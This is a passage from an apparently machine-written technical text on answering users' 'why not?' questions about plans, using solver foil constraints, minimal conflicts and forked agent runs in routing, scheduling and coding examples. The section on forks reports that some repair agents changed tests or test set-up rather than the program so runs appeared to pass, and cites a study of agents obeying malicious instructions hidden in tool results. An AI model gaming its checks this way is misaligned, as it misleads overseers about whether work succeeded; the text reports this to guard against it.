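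4. Add the constraint to the domain model, change nothing else, and solve again. This gives J(q), the best cost under the foil constraint q.
5. Compare the new plan with the original, both in cost and in contents.
6. Report the verdict, the size of the difference and the reason, and show the foil plan.

The original plan, ABC, takes 50 minutes, and the solver confirms that no tour is shorter. The question "Why not B first?" adds the constraint that B is the first stop, which leaves BAC and BCA. The solver returns BCA, which takes 60 minutes. Both ABC and BCA use the roads between B and C and between A and the depot. BCA replaces the road between A and B (10 minutes) and the one between C and the depot (20) with the road between the depot and B (15) and the one between A and C (25). The replaced roads take 30 minutes and the new ones take 40, which accounts for the 10-minute difference.

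### The price of a foil

The price of a foil is the extra cost of the best plan that contains it:

price = J(q) − J*

| Result of the second solve | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| J(q) equals J* | The foil is as good as the best plan |
| J(q) is higher than J* | The foil is worse than the best plan, by the price |
| The solver proves that no plan exists | The foil is impossible |
| The solver runs out of time without finding a plan | Nothing yet |

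Adding the foil constraint can never lower the optimal cost, because every plan that satisfies it is also a plan for the original problem, and J* is the lowest cost among all of those. For example, two of the van's six tours start at B, and the shorter of those two can't be shorter than the shortest of all six. The argument depends on the foil only removing plans, and Krarup and colleagues' definition requires this by stating that any plan for the restricted problem must also be a plan for the original.

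For the same reason, making a foil more specific never lowers its price. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about optimisation models in plain language. In one example, a user asks why the plan doesn't include a steam boiler or a furnace to supply heat. The system adds the constraint that the plan must build at least one of them and solves again. The cheapest such plan builds the boiler and costs $1.329 million, compared with $0.673 million for the original, so the price is $656,000. A user who wanted the furnace learns that it would cost at least that much extra, but not the exact amount.

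The last row of the table is easy to confuse with the one above it. When Krarup and colleagues put 840 generated questions to a planner with a limit of three minutes (six for one large problem), 86 ended without a plan. Some of those foils may be impossible, and others may only be hard. OptiChat gives its language model standard code that can cause the same confusion. The code stops the solver after five minutes and prints "Model is infeasible or unbounded" whenever the solver has not reached a proven optimum, even if it only ran out of time. It also prints the solver's real status a few lines earlier, so a careful language model can notice the difference.

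### When the first plan was not the best

A language-model agent often writes its plan without a solver, and the plan may cost more than J*. The user is then comparing the foil with a plan that has some waste in it. If the original plan costs J₀, the difference the user sees is

J(q) − J₀ = (J(q) − J*) − (J₀ − J*)

or the foil's price minus the plan's waste. It is negative for one of these three questions about the 60-minute tour ACB:

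| Question | J(q) | Compared with ACB (60) | Compared with the best tour (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why not B second?" | 50 | 10 minutes faster | No difference |
| "Why not B first?" | 60 | No difference | 10 minutes slower |
| "Why not A second?" | 70 | 10 minutes slower | 20 minutes slower |

Only asking about putting B second exposes the agent's mistake. If the user asked about putting B first, an agent that skipped step 2 would correctly say that the two plans are equally good, but it would miss that ABC beats both by 10 minutes. Solving the problem without the foil takes one extra run and finds the mistake whatever the user asks.

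Dedicated planning programs produce inefficient plans too, because many of them stop at a good plan without proving it is the best. Krarup and colleagues generated their 840 questions at random, yet on the harder problems many of the foils led to better plans than the originals. In the most extreme case, forcing a different action at one point shortened a warehouse and delivery plan from about 256 time units to 171. The researchers attribute such improvements to the added constraint, which can remove the part of the search where the planner had been making little progress.

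An apparent improvement can also come from a mistake in the domain model. Suppose the van has to collect a parcel at C and bring it to B, and A has a deadline at minute 30, so ACB is the best tour. An agent might plan ACB correctly from the user's message but leave the parcel out of the domain model. The solver would then return ABC and a saving of 10 minutes. The agent should therefore check the solver's plan against the original request, line by line, before announcing that the user has found a better plan.

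### Compiling a question into a planning problem

Many solvers accept constraints directly, so "B is the first stop" is one extra line. Planning programs often don't. They take a list of actions, each with conditions and effects, along with a starting state and a goal, and they have no separate place for "and use this action somewhere". Krarup and colleagues get round this by compiling the constraint, which means rewriting the actions, the starting state and the goal so that only plans with the foil can succeed. The planner then solves what looks like an ordinary problem. Applied to the van, their rewritings look like this:

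| Foil constraint | Rewriting |
|---|---|
| Use the road from A to C | Add a fact, "has driven A to C", which only that drive makes true, and add the fact to the goal |
| Don't use the road from A to B | Add a fact, "has not driven A to B", which is true at the start and which that drive makes false, and add the fact to the goal |
| Visit C before B | Let the visit to B start only once the visit to C has made a new fact true |
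| Visit B by minute 15, and at no other time | Let the visit to B start only while a new fact is true, have the model switch that fact off at minute 15, and add the visit to the goal |
| After A, go to C instead of B | Run the original plan as far as A, go to C, and give the planner the resulting state as its new starting point |

The compiled problem contains extra facts and renamed actions, and an error in any of them could lead the solver to return a plan that doesn't work. Krarup and colleagues therefore translate each new plan back and check it against the original problem with a separate validation program.

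In the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry, Tom prepares shelf 1 and then drives to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. A user might ask why. If that drive is forbidden, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20.0. In that plan, Tom blocks the way to shelf 1, so Jerry can't deliver the second pallet there, and Tom has to go back and fetch it. Tom drives to shelf 2 in the original plan to get out of Jerry's way. A free-form answer could also have given this reason, but here the user can see it by comparing the two plans.

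The compiled problems took about as long to solve as the originals. For each test problem, the median change in planning time was either a decrease or an increase of less than 4 seconds, though individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. To imitate a long series of questions, the researchers also added up to twelve constraints to each of 30 problems. With all twelve in place, the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems. When it failed, the cause was usually a single constraint that made the problem much harder rather than a gradual slowdown.

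#### Plans with continuous change

A planner for the warehouse robots only has to handle actions that start and finish. A planner for a car must also handle quantities that change continuously, such as speed. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the compile-and-solve method to hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, and covers eight kinds of question. Sarwar and two colleagues had published the core of the method in 2023.

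Most of the eight are about actions, much as in Krarup and colleagues' taxonomy. Questions about duration need a different method. If a user asks why the car didn't brake later, there are infinitely many later moments, and the planner can't try each one. Sarwar adds a time variable to the model with a condition on it, such as "later than in the original plan", and lets the planner choose the moment. If the user asks why the whole plan isn't shorter, the method sets a time limit and solves again, lowering the limit until it finds no plan.

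In Sarwar's running example, a car has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop, and its acceleration can be 1, 0 or −1. The planner SMTPlan+ returned a plan that accelerates for 1 unit of time, coasts for 30 and brakes for 1, which takes 32 in total. Accelerating for 5.5 units of time and then braking for 5.5 covers the distance in 11. The plan was valid but took almost three times as long as necessary. Asking "Why not accelerate for longer?" would have exposed this.

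It is also harder to prove that a hybrid planning problem has no solution. In general, no algorithm can decide whether one exists, so when a planner finds nothing, there may be no plan or the planner may have failed to find it. Sarwar uses a verification tool to check whether the system can reach the goal within set bounds. This can prove that no plan exists within those bounds, and an honest answer has to include them ("There is no way to do this within 50 time units").

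### When a language model writes the constraint

Krarup and colleagues had users fill in a form for each question, so the constraint always came from a template. OptiChat accepts any question in ordinary language. An expert first supplies the optimisation model as program code. Language models then describe each part of the model in words, sort incoming questions into types, and turn the results into an answer. For most types they only have to choose a ready-made function and fill in its arguments. Why-not questions are too varied for this, so a language model writes the new constraint as code, the solver runs it, and another language model reviews the code and its output.

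Chen and colleagues tested the system on 24 optimisation models of problems such as supply chains, refineries and production schedules, with about 1,000 variables on average. Twenty-nine people with experience in optimisation wrote 172 questions and answers. Besides "why not?" questions, the four other types cover how to repair a problem that has no solution, what a value in the plan is, how sensitive the result is to an input, and what would happen if an input changed.

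| Language model | Why-not questions answered correctly | Range over the other four types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.2% | 53.8% to 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 84.6% to 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.2% | 84.6% to 94.9% |
| o3 | 78.4% | 87.2% to 97.4% |

Why-not questions were clearly the hardest type for the three stronger models. The percentages are based on 37 why-not questions, of which o3 got 29 right, so a difference of two or three questions between models means little. All four models are well behind current ones, and o3's lead suggests that better reasoning helps a lot. The gap between why-not questions and the rest is more interesting, because the solver was the same for all of them, while the amount the language model had to write itself differed.

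Chen and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds: code or function calls that failed to run, questions assigned the wrong type, and logic errors, where the code ran but didn't express what the user meant. Over all question types, logic errors made up 21.9% of GPT-4.1's errors and 65.0% of o3's. Because o3 made fewer errors overall, these shares come to roughly six logic errors for GPT-4.1 and twelve for o3. The stronger model, o3, was right more often, but it also gave more wrong answers that looked right, whereas after a crash the user at least knows there is no answer yet. Perhaps on some of the questions where GPT-4.1's code crashed, o3 wrote code that ran but didn't express what the user meant.

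Comparing totals doesn't catch every error of this kind. Chen and colleagues report rare cases in which a wrong constraint led to the right total, and they checked by hand the constraints behind answers that an automatic comparison had marked correct. Suppose a user asks about the van's route, "Why not C first?", and the language model writes "C comes before B". The solver returns CBA at 50 minutes, which is also the correct result for C first. If the van must reach A by minute 30, the right constraint has no solution, but the wrong one gives ACB at 60 minutes. The agent would then tell the user that an impossible request adds ten minutes. An evaluator who had tested only the version without the deadline would have marked the translation correct.

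One of the two worked examples in OptiChat's prompt reverses the constraint. The question is why the plan shouldn't have a production cost larger than the transportation cost, but the sample code requires the production cost to be no larger than the transportation cost, which the recommended plan already satisfies. The solver would return the same plan at the same cost, and the user would hear that the alternative is just as good.

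Step 3 of the procedure catches this mistake without running the solver again. A foil is something the plan doesn't do, so if the original plan satisfies the constraint, either the constraint is wrong or the user has misread the plan. If the user has misread it, the right reply is that the plan already does what they want. The check would not have caught "C comes before B", because the original plan, ABC, violates that too. In such cases, the agent has to show the user the constraint in words, along with the foil plan.

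When a language model puts the solver's result into words, it can also add explanations that the solver did not establish. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a manager asks why a company needs two recovery centres for used products when each one costs so much. The system limits the plan to one centre, and the solver finds no solution. The reply reports this correctly but adds that a single centre "might not have sufficient capacity". The solver established only that one centre is impossible. Insufficient capacity is a sensible guess at the reason, but the reason could also be distance or a delivery deadline.

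### Finding the constraints that clash

Solvers can also supply the reason. If a set of constraints has no solution, a minimal conflict is a subset that also has no solution but gains one when any single constraint is dropped. Optimisation researchers call it an irreducible infeasible subsystem. One simple way to find a minimal conflict is to remove the constraints one at a time and test the rest. If the rest still has no solution, the removed constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The constraints left at the end form a minimal conflict.

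For "Why not C first?" with the deadline at A and fixed driving times, a minimal conflict contains three constraints: C is the first stop, the van has to serve A, and it has to reach A by minute 30. Neither customer B nor the return to the depot is in the conflict, so the user can see that dropping B wouldn't help.

Lera-Leri and colleagues use minimal conflicts to explain foils that are worse as well as foils that are impossible. They don't ask the solver for the best plan with the foil. They ask whether any plan satisfies three things at once:

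- the original constraints
- the foil constraint
- a bound, which requires the plan to be at least as good as the original

If the solver finds a plan that satisfies both the foil and the bound, the foil is equally good, and the plan proves it. Lera-Leri and colleagues' system correctly judges moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 3 this way, whereas GPT-4o on its own had in effect answered that the move was impossible. If no such plan exists, the solver extracts a minimal conflict. If the conflict doesn't include the bound, the foil is impossible. If it does, Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that the foil is possible but worse.

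That last conclusion doesn't always hold, because a problem can have several minimal conflicts and the solver returns only one. Suppose A has its deadline at minute 30 and the user asks, "Why not C, then A, then B?" The van would reach A at minute 45, so the tour is impossible. It would also take 70 minutes, which exceeds the bound of 50. The deadline and the bound each rule out the foil on their own. If the solver returns the conflict with the bound, the user hears only that the tour is slower and may accept the delay. The agent can check by solving again without the bound. If the solver still finds no plan, the foil is impossible.

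Solving without the bound also shows how much worse the user's alternative is. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave this out on purpose because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. That is defensible when the explanation is meant to teach a student how a degree fits together. It suits a dispatcher less well, since whether to send the van to B first may depend entirely on whether doing so adds 5 minutes or 50. An agent can report both the size of the difference and the conflict that explains it. A builder can also loosen the bound to whatever the user would accept, and ask why no B-first tour takes less than 55 minutes.

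#### From a list of constraints to an explanation

A minimal conflict can be hard to read. The one for moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 4 contains eight constraints besides the user's own, including which subjects run only in autumn and which subjects depend on others. Lera-Leri and colleagues use templates to turn each constraint into a sentence, such as "Subject u is compulsory", and connect two sentences whenever their constraints involve the same decision. They call the result a graph of reasons.

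The graph is always connected. If it split into two separate parts, each part would have a solution on its own, because removing anything from a minimal conflict makes it solvable. The two parts would share no decisions, so their solutions could be combined and there would be no conflict. Every reason in the graph is therefore linked to the user's question, directly or through other reasons.

GPT-4o then wrote the explanation from the graph. For comparison, the researchers also gave it the same sentences as a list, without the connections between them. They measured completeness, the share of the reasons in the conflict that the explanation mentions, on 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about project schedules.

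| Problem | Completeness with the graph | Completeness with the list | Words with the graph | Words with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 84% | 64% | 82 | 62 |
| Project schedules | 85% | 69% | 107 | 85 |

The list was enough when there were fewer than five reasons. The graph helped most with five to ten reasons, where explanations written from it included about 30% more of the reasons than those written from the list. For the semester-4 question, the explanation written from the list included three of the eight reasons. It left out that Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, and instead included the claim that "university rules may restrict" when students can take certain subjects. Semester 4 would be fine without the constraints it left out.

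Completeness measures only whether an explanation mentions the reasons, not whether it connects them correctly or adds false ones, and the researchers have not yet tested the explanations on students. A readability formula estimated that the degree-plan explanations require almost 21 years of formal education, with or without the graph, which is more than most undergraduates have. Even with the graph, the explanations left out about one reason in six. When the foil is impossible, the missing reason may be the one constraint the user could have changed, so it seems safer to print the template sentences underneath the prose.

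Finding a conflict is usually quick. For degree plans, it took around a hundredth of a second, about as long as making the plan. Project schedules with 30 to 90 activities took a median of 31.2 seconds to solve and 3.3 seconds to explain, and more than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. The hardest schedules took over 10,000 seconds to solve, so a method that doesn't have to solve for another best plan can save a lot of time. A few types of question, such as why a subject isn't in the plan, took much longer to answer than the rest, and the researchers don't know why.

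### How far the guarantee reaches

If a solver runs to completion, its result is certain for the domain model and constraint it received. A mistake in either can make the answer wrong, and a wrong answer looks just as exact as a correct one.

The van's rule about direct roads is an example. If the drivers are free to choose their roads, BCA takes 55 minutes, because the van can go back past B on its way from C to A and save 5 minutes. ABC still takes 50, so starting at B adds 5 minutes. An agent with the direct-road rule in its model would report 10 minutes, with a proof, and the van would be back 5 minutes early. Further solving would not reveal the error, and neither would Krarup and colleagues' validation program, which checks new plans against the same model.

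Constraints that everyone in the business takes for granted are easy to leave out of a domain model. If the model lacks a driver's lunch break, the solver will report alternatives that leave no time for one as feasible and cheap. OptiChat's accuracy figures don't include such mistakes, because the system started from expert-written models and the correct answers came from the same models. An agent that writes its own domain model from a user's message adds a source of error that none of these studies measured.

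Lera-Leri and colleagues used ten question templates for degree plans and eight for project schedules, each with an expert-written constraint. If the system picks the right template, the constraint is right, but a student who asks for a lighter semester before a summer job may find that no template fits. A language model that writes its own constraints can attempt any question but will sometimes misinterpret it. A builder can use templates for common questions and have the model translate the rest, marking those translations as interpretations for the user to confirm.

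The agent should state the assumptions its verdict depends on in terms the user can check. "Starting at B takes 10 minutes longer" leaves out the rule about direct roads. If the agent adds "because the van then has to use the 25-minute road between A and C", a driver who knows the area can reply that nobody goes that way.

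## Running the alternative and comparing the outcomes

A solver needs a domain model, which rarely exists for a software repository, a booking website or an office computer. The agent can instead find out what an alternative leads to by trying it. If a user asks "Why not fix it in the parser?", the agent can go back to the point where it chose to fix the bug elsewhere, change the parser instead, finish the task and see whether the tests pass. Real programs produce each result, so the answer avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts every step.

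1. Find the step in the record where the agent took the action the user is asking about.
2. Restore the state at that step in two separate copies.
3. In one copy, carry out the foil as if the agent had chosen it. In the other, take the original action again.
4. Let the agent continue in both copies, with the same model, tools and limits.
5. Score both finished runs with the same test.
6. Check that the foil run still satisfies the foil constraint at the end.
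7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 and compare how often each branch succeeds, or what it costs on average.

Comparing past runs in which the agent happened to choose the foil with runs in which it didn't can mislead, so it is a poor substitute for forcing the choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a system that maps the choices people and agents make when they analyse data, and links those choices to results in this way. It warns that certain choices tend to occur together and that nobody assigned them at random. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a whole module only after a small fix has failed. Rewrites will then have a low success rate because the bugs were hard, and the agent will wrongly conclude that rewriting causes failures.

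### Restoring the state and forcing the foil

The copies have to include the conversation as well as the files, because the agent's next action depends on both. *TraceGraph* (2026) copies both when a software agent seems to be stuck. It then continues from that state in three ways: with no change, with more randomness in the model's choices, and with a short note about what seems to be going wrong.

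The easiest way to make an agent follow the foil is to give it a note ("Fix it in the parser instead"), but the note may tell the agent something it didn't know at the time, such as where the bug is. If the foil branch then does better, the hint may be part of the reason. Carrying out the foil's first action directly avoids most of this problem.

If nobody saved a copy of the state, the agent may be able to rebuild it by repeating its recorded tool calls. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of how agents come to obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results, does this in a simulated environment. It checks that the rebuilt prompt matches the recorded one byte for byte, then runs several branches from that point. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works for agents served through an API.

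Programs that keep their state in memory are harder to restore. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives the example of agents that design computer chips in long sessions with interactive tools. If returning to an earlier state means loading a saved file and restarting the tool, agents either try fewer alternatives or spend a lot of time and memory on each one. The researchers propose copying the live session instead.

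The agent must not be able to change the test that scores the runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* sorted the failures of its repair agents and found that 6.6% came from runs in which the agent had changed the tests or their set-up instead of the program. Such a run can appear to pass, and if this happens in only one branch, the comparison will wrongly favour that branch.

### Forks of software tasks

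*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, published in September 2026, uses forks to train an agent that repairs software. The agent runs on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. It receives a bug report and has up to 50 turns to fix the bug, with five tools for viewing files, editing files, running commands, running tests and submitting the repair. The repair then scores 1 if it passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it fails.

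After each run, the training procedure picks up to four steps, preferring those where the model was unsure and those that changed files. It restores the state at each of these steps, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The original action then gets this credit:

credit = score of the original run − score of the forked run

An action gets a credit of 1 if the original run passed and the fork failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both had the same result. Trained this way, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. The same model trained only on the final result of each run solved 36.4%, or 36.7% when it trained for as long on the same machines. The forks evidently provide some information about individual decisions, at least when averaged over tens of thousands of them.

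The researchers also logged what happened in 20,000 forks. Because scores are only 0 or 1, the average credit in each group shows how often the original run passed.

| What happened to the alternative | Share of forks | Original run passed |
|---|---|---|
| The action was valid and the run passed | 42% | 95% |
| The action was valid and the run failed | 46% | 40% |
| The action was invalid from the start | 12% | not known |

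Multiplied out, these figures mean that both runs ended the same way in about 68% of all forks. The original did better in about 18%, and a valid alternative did better in about 2%. For most forks, a truthful answer to "Why not the other action?" would have been that the choice made no difference to whether the repair worked.

The 2% probably understates how often a user's alternative would win, because the model proposed these alternatives itself and a user may know something it doesn't. Trying several alternatives also helps; in a separate comparison, at least one of up to four forks beat the original in 12% of runs.

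#### Two forks up close

In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in serialization, the conversion of a program's data into a form it can store or send. It made a correct edit at turn 12, ran a focused test at turn 14 and submitted a repair that passed. In the fork, a more sweeping rewrite replaced that edit. The rewrite also passed the focused test, but it broke a previously passing test that checked whether data is unchanged after being converted and converted back.

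If the agent had run only the focused test in both branches, it would have told the user that the rewrite was equally good, when in fact the rewrite fixes this bug and causes another. A comparison therefore needs the full test suite, even if the user asked about only one bug.

In another task, the alternative was better. The agent edited the code that checks a function's parameters but made a typo in an error message, and it failed a hidden test that compared the exact wording. The fork made a slightly different edit at the same turn, happened to get the message right, and passed. Asking "Why not the other edit?" would have exposed the mistake. But the typo accounts for the difference, and the agent could have corrected it without changing its approach. An answer that said only "the other edit works and mine doesn't" would be correct but would mislead the user about why the original edit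 failed.

One pair of runs doesn't establish what an action contributed, because the agent makes random choices in both runs after they diverge.

#### What has to change to answer a user

The training procedure chooses both the step and the alternative, and skips steps where the model is nearly certain of its action. A user may ask about one of those skipped steps, and may suggest something the model would almost never do. To answer, the agent has to write an action that satisfies the user's foil constraint.

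One fork per step is also enough for training, because errors average out over up to 96,000 forks. A user asking about one decision needs repeated new runs of both the foil and the original action. People often ask "why not?" after something has gone wrong, and that run may have been unlucky. If the agent compares that one failure with new runs of the foil, the foil will look better than it is.

Repeating a fork need not take much compute. Counterfactual Rollout Replay used 133 GPU-hours for at most 96,000 forks, or about five GPU-seconds each. A fork starts partway through a task, so the model wrote only about 440 tokens per fork, compared with about 3,200 for a full run. Larger models and longer tasks need far more compute, but starting partway still reduces the amount.

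The researchers also removed tasks with unreliable tests. They ran the tests three times on the known correct repair, in a different order each time, and dropped the task if the results differed. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. A user's own project may well have unreliable tests too. The agent can't exclude the project, but it can run the tests several times on the same finished files to see how much of the difference between two branches comes from the tests.

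### Short forks and stored corrections

Two other systems use forks for similar purposes. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to collect better training examples for coding agents. When a run reaches a point where earlier attempts at the same bug went wrong or diverged, the system copies the state and runs two candidate actions for a couple of steps each. A language model then decides which branch made more progress, without knowing which action the agent would have taken by default. The agent continues from that branch, and the system discards the other.

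In 968 such comparisons, the alternative replaced the default 37% of the time. Models trained on the resulting examples solved about two percentage points more tasks than models trained on independent runs (65.7% versus 63.3% on one benchmark, 42.8% versus 41.2% on another). Part of that gain is uncertain, because when the researchers compared the full system with a version that ignored earlier attempts, the 95% intervals for the difference included zero on both benchmarks.

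Hiding which branch is the default is worth copying whenever a language model judges the outcomes, because the model may defend the agent's own plan if it knows which one that is. Stopping after two steps is not worth copying, because in the serialization example both branches would have looked fine at that point, and the sweeping rewrite might even have seemed to be making more progress. To answer a user's question, the agent has to run both branches to the end and keep the losing one, which often contains the answer.

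*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses forks to build an agent's memory. When an action fails, the system writes up to four versions of it, each with one part changed, tries each from a copy of the same state, and stores those that score better than the original. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" might contain "age > 18" by mistake. The system tries "age >= 18", confirms that the result improves, and saves the correction with the condition that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value.

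With gpt-oss-120b, this memory raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. The suggested corrections helped much more when the system tried them before storing them. In a comparison over four kinds of task, the full system gained 18.5 points for one type of agent and 8.2 for another, but only 5.2 and 2.1 when it stored the corrections untested.

The system looks only at failed actions and keeps only improvements, so its stored results can answer a "why not?" question with "that would have been better" but never with "that would have been worse". To support both answers, a builder would have to store the failed alternatives as well. The condition attached to each record also matters. On tasks that looked like an earlier one but needed the opposite correction, using a stored record did harm in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when the researchers removed the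 conditions. An agent that answers from an earlier fork should therefore check that the circumstances still match.

### Letting a language model question a simulator

In the methods so far, someone has already decided which alternative to run. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, leave that decision to a language model. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of cars in a driving simulator. The model can give the simulator four commands:

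| Command | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| whatif | Makes a car carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given moment, and continues |
| remove | Runs the scene again without a particular car |
| add | Runs the scene again with an extra car |
| what | Looks up what a car was doing at a given moment |

After each command, the model reads the result, drafts an explanation, and requests another simulation or stops. It can repeat this cycle up to ten times, and on average it stopped after about five.

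In one scenario, a car changes to the left lane because another car has cut in front of it and is slowing down to turn right. When asked why the car changed lanes, GPT-4.1 without the simulator said that the other car had moved ahead and created space, which is almost the opposite of what happened. In an example run with the simulator, the model first forced the car to stay in its lane, and safety, distance and efficiency all got worse. It then removed the other car, and the first car stayed in its lane without being forced to.

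The "whatif" command shows that the foil is worse, and "remove" shows why. A coding agent can test the reason with a third branch. If a new library seems to have failed because the installed version of Python is too old, the agent can run that branch with a newer Python and see whether the failure disappears.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five cars, using five language models. Another model, Claude 3.5, did all the judging. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict each car's goal and next action, choosing from four options.

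| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, with simulator | Goal predicted, alone | Goal predicted, with simulator | Next action, alone | Next action, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
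| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

The simulator raised the correctness rating for all five models and the accuracy of goal predictions for four, but predictions of the next action got worse for three. The standard errors are about 0.3 for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions, so most of the individual differences could be noise.

The comparison also favours AXIS because the system drafts an explanation in every round and the researchers reported the draft that the judge had rated highest for correctness and user preference, whereas a model without the simulator had only one attempt. Some of the gain in correctness would appear even if the later drafts were no better on average. The researchers call for a study with human participants because their judge marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people may not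 want.

AXIS did worst when the explanation depended on a driver behaving irrationally or on a car hidden from view. The models assumed everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never ran a simulation in which someone broke them. A user's "why not?" question partly solves this problem, because the user supplies the alternative to run. The model still has to work out why the outcomes differ, and it can miss any cause it doesn't test by removing it.

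### When a fork stops testing the foil

An agent that is forced to take one action may later undo it. Suppose the user asks why the agent didn't use a different date library. In the fork, the agent installs that library, gets an error, uninstalls it and writes the same code as before. The tests pass, so the two libraries look equally good, even though the finished program doesn't contain the one the user asked about. The agent is more likely to do this because the conversation still contains its arguments for its first plan.

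Checking the foil constraint on each finished run catches the runs that drifted back, but the agent then has to decide what to do with them. Suppose it runs the foil 20 times. It keeps the new library in 12 runs, of which 6 pass, and returns to the old one in the other 8, all of which pass.

| Question | Runs that count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "What if you had tried the new library first?" | All 20 | 70% |
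| "What if you had used the new library?" | The 12 that kept it | 50% |

The 50% is closer to what the user probably wants to know, but it may still overstate how well the new library works. The agent may have abandoned the library in the runs where it caused the most trouble, leaving the easier runs in the count. For a cleaner test, the agent should instruct every run in the fork to keep the new library and every run in the original branch to keep the old one.

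The opposite problem arises when the agent sticks to the foil but completes it badly. In the van example, suppose there is no deadline at A and the agent has no solver. The user asks "Why not B first?", and the agent forks its plan at the depot and drives to B. Its conversation still contains the list "A, B, C", so it crosses off B and continues with A and then C. This tour, BAC, takes 70 minutes, while BCA would take 60. The agent therefore reports that going to B first adds 20 minutes to the original tour, when it needs to add only 10.

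The answer would be wrong even if every drive in that fork were real and correctly timed, because the agent planned the original tour as a whole but improvised the end of the foil. The builder can correct this by having the agent replan the rest of the task after it takes the foil's first action.

Running several continuations also helps. If the agent finds the good ending in 30% of its attempts, five attempts will include it 83% of the time, and ten attempts 97% of the time. When each step takes a fixed time, as in the van example, a single 60-minute run proves that the foil can be done in 60 minutes. When the outcome depends on chance, the best of ten runs may just have been lucky, so the agent should report the average.

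A solver can prove that a foil is impossible if the problem is formally stated, but running forks can't, however many the agent runs. If all 20 runs of a foil fail, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The agent should say "I tried this 20 times and it never worked", and give the error that stopped it.

### What a fork cannot copy

A fork copies the agent's computer, but not the bank, the airline or the person who received an email. An agent that continues freely in a fork might pay a bill twice or send a customer a second, contradictory message. The builder has to cut the fork off from outside services or connect it to test versions of them.

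Counterfactual Rollout Replay records every web request and response while the correct repair runs, then plays the responses back during training. If an agent sends a request that doesn't match a recorded one, the system reports an error and drops the task. That is acceptable in training, but running a foil will probably require new requests. Suppose the agent booked the nine o'clock flight and the user asks, "Why not the one at noon?" The recorded search page shows what the noon flight cost, but no recording shows whether the airline would have accepted the booking.

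When the recordings cover only part of the alternative, the agent can run it as far as they go, then either stop or predict the rest and say where the prediction begins. If a user asks why it didn't book the noon flight, it might reply, "The noon flight cost $40 more when I searched. I can't tell whether seats were still available." Searching again today could mislead the user, since the price and availability may have changed.

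Builders also have to decide in advance what to save. An agent that saves a copy only when a user asks about yesterday's decision can't restore yesterday's files. Saving a copy before each action that changes something, such as an edit, a deletion or an installation, would cover most of the decisions that users ask about.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent runs its original repair 20 times from the fork and 17 runs pass. It runs the foil 20 times and 12 pass. The success rates are 85% and 60%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The usual formula for the 95% interval around a gap between two rates is

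gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs in each branch. Here it gives 25 ± 27, or roughly −2 to 52. The foil may be much worse than the original or very slightly better, and 40 runs have not settled which. With 80 runs of each branch at the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 12 to 38, and the agent can say that the foil is worse.

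Running each plan once gives very little evidence about which is better. If the original plan truly succeeds 85% of the time and the alternative 60%, a single pair of runs will show the original succeeding and the alternative failing only 34% of the time. The reverse happens 9% of the time. In the other 57% of cases both runs end the same way, so an agent that ran each plan once would most often tell the user that the choice made no difference.

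Detecting a small gap takes far more runs. To distinguish 85% from 80%, the agent would need about 440 runs of each branch. Few users would pay for that many, and a five-point gap seldom matters for a single task. It makes sense to decide beforehand how large a gap would change the user's mind, and to do enough runs to detect it. The agent should also fix the number of runs before it starts. If it stops as soon as the gap looks convincing, it will report chance differences as real more often than the interval's confidence level implies.

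The agent's answer should include the counts, which fit in one sentence: "Fixing it in the parser passed the tests in 12 of 20 runs, and my fix passed in 17 of 20, so mine is probably more reliable, but with so few runs the two could still be equally reliable." If the agent says only "The parser fix is less reliable," the reader can't tell how weak the evidence is.

Another way to deal with chance is to remove it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which produces training data for agents that use tools, restores the same state before trying each of three candidate actions. It allows randomness only in choosing the candidates, and after that the model always picks its most likely next word. Each action then needs only one run, but a foil that succeeds 60% of the time may fail on the most likely path, and the agent would report that it doesn't work. Some randomness can remain even with this setting. Counterfactual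 Rollout Replay used it to test two untrained agents three times, and their success rates still varied by about 1.5 points between tests.

### Using the same luck in both branches

Real runs, like predictions, are best compared under the same conditions. Giving both branches the same random outcomes removes much of the noise from the comparison. In software tests, that can mean fixing the test order and the seed of every random number generator. Controlling the randomness in the model's own choices takes a little more work.

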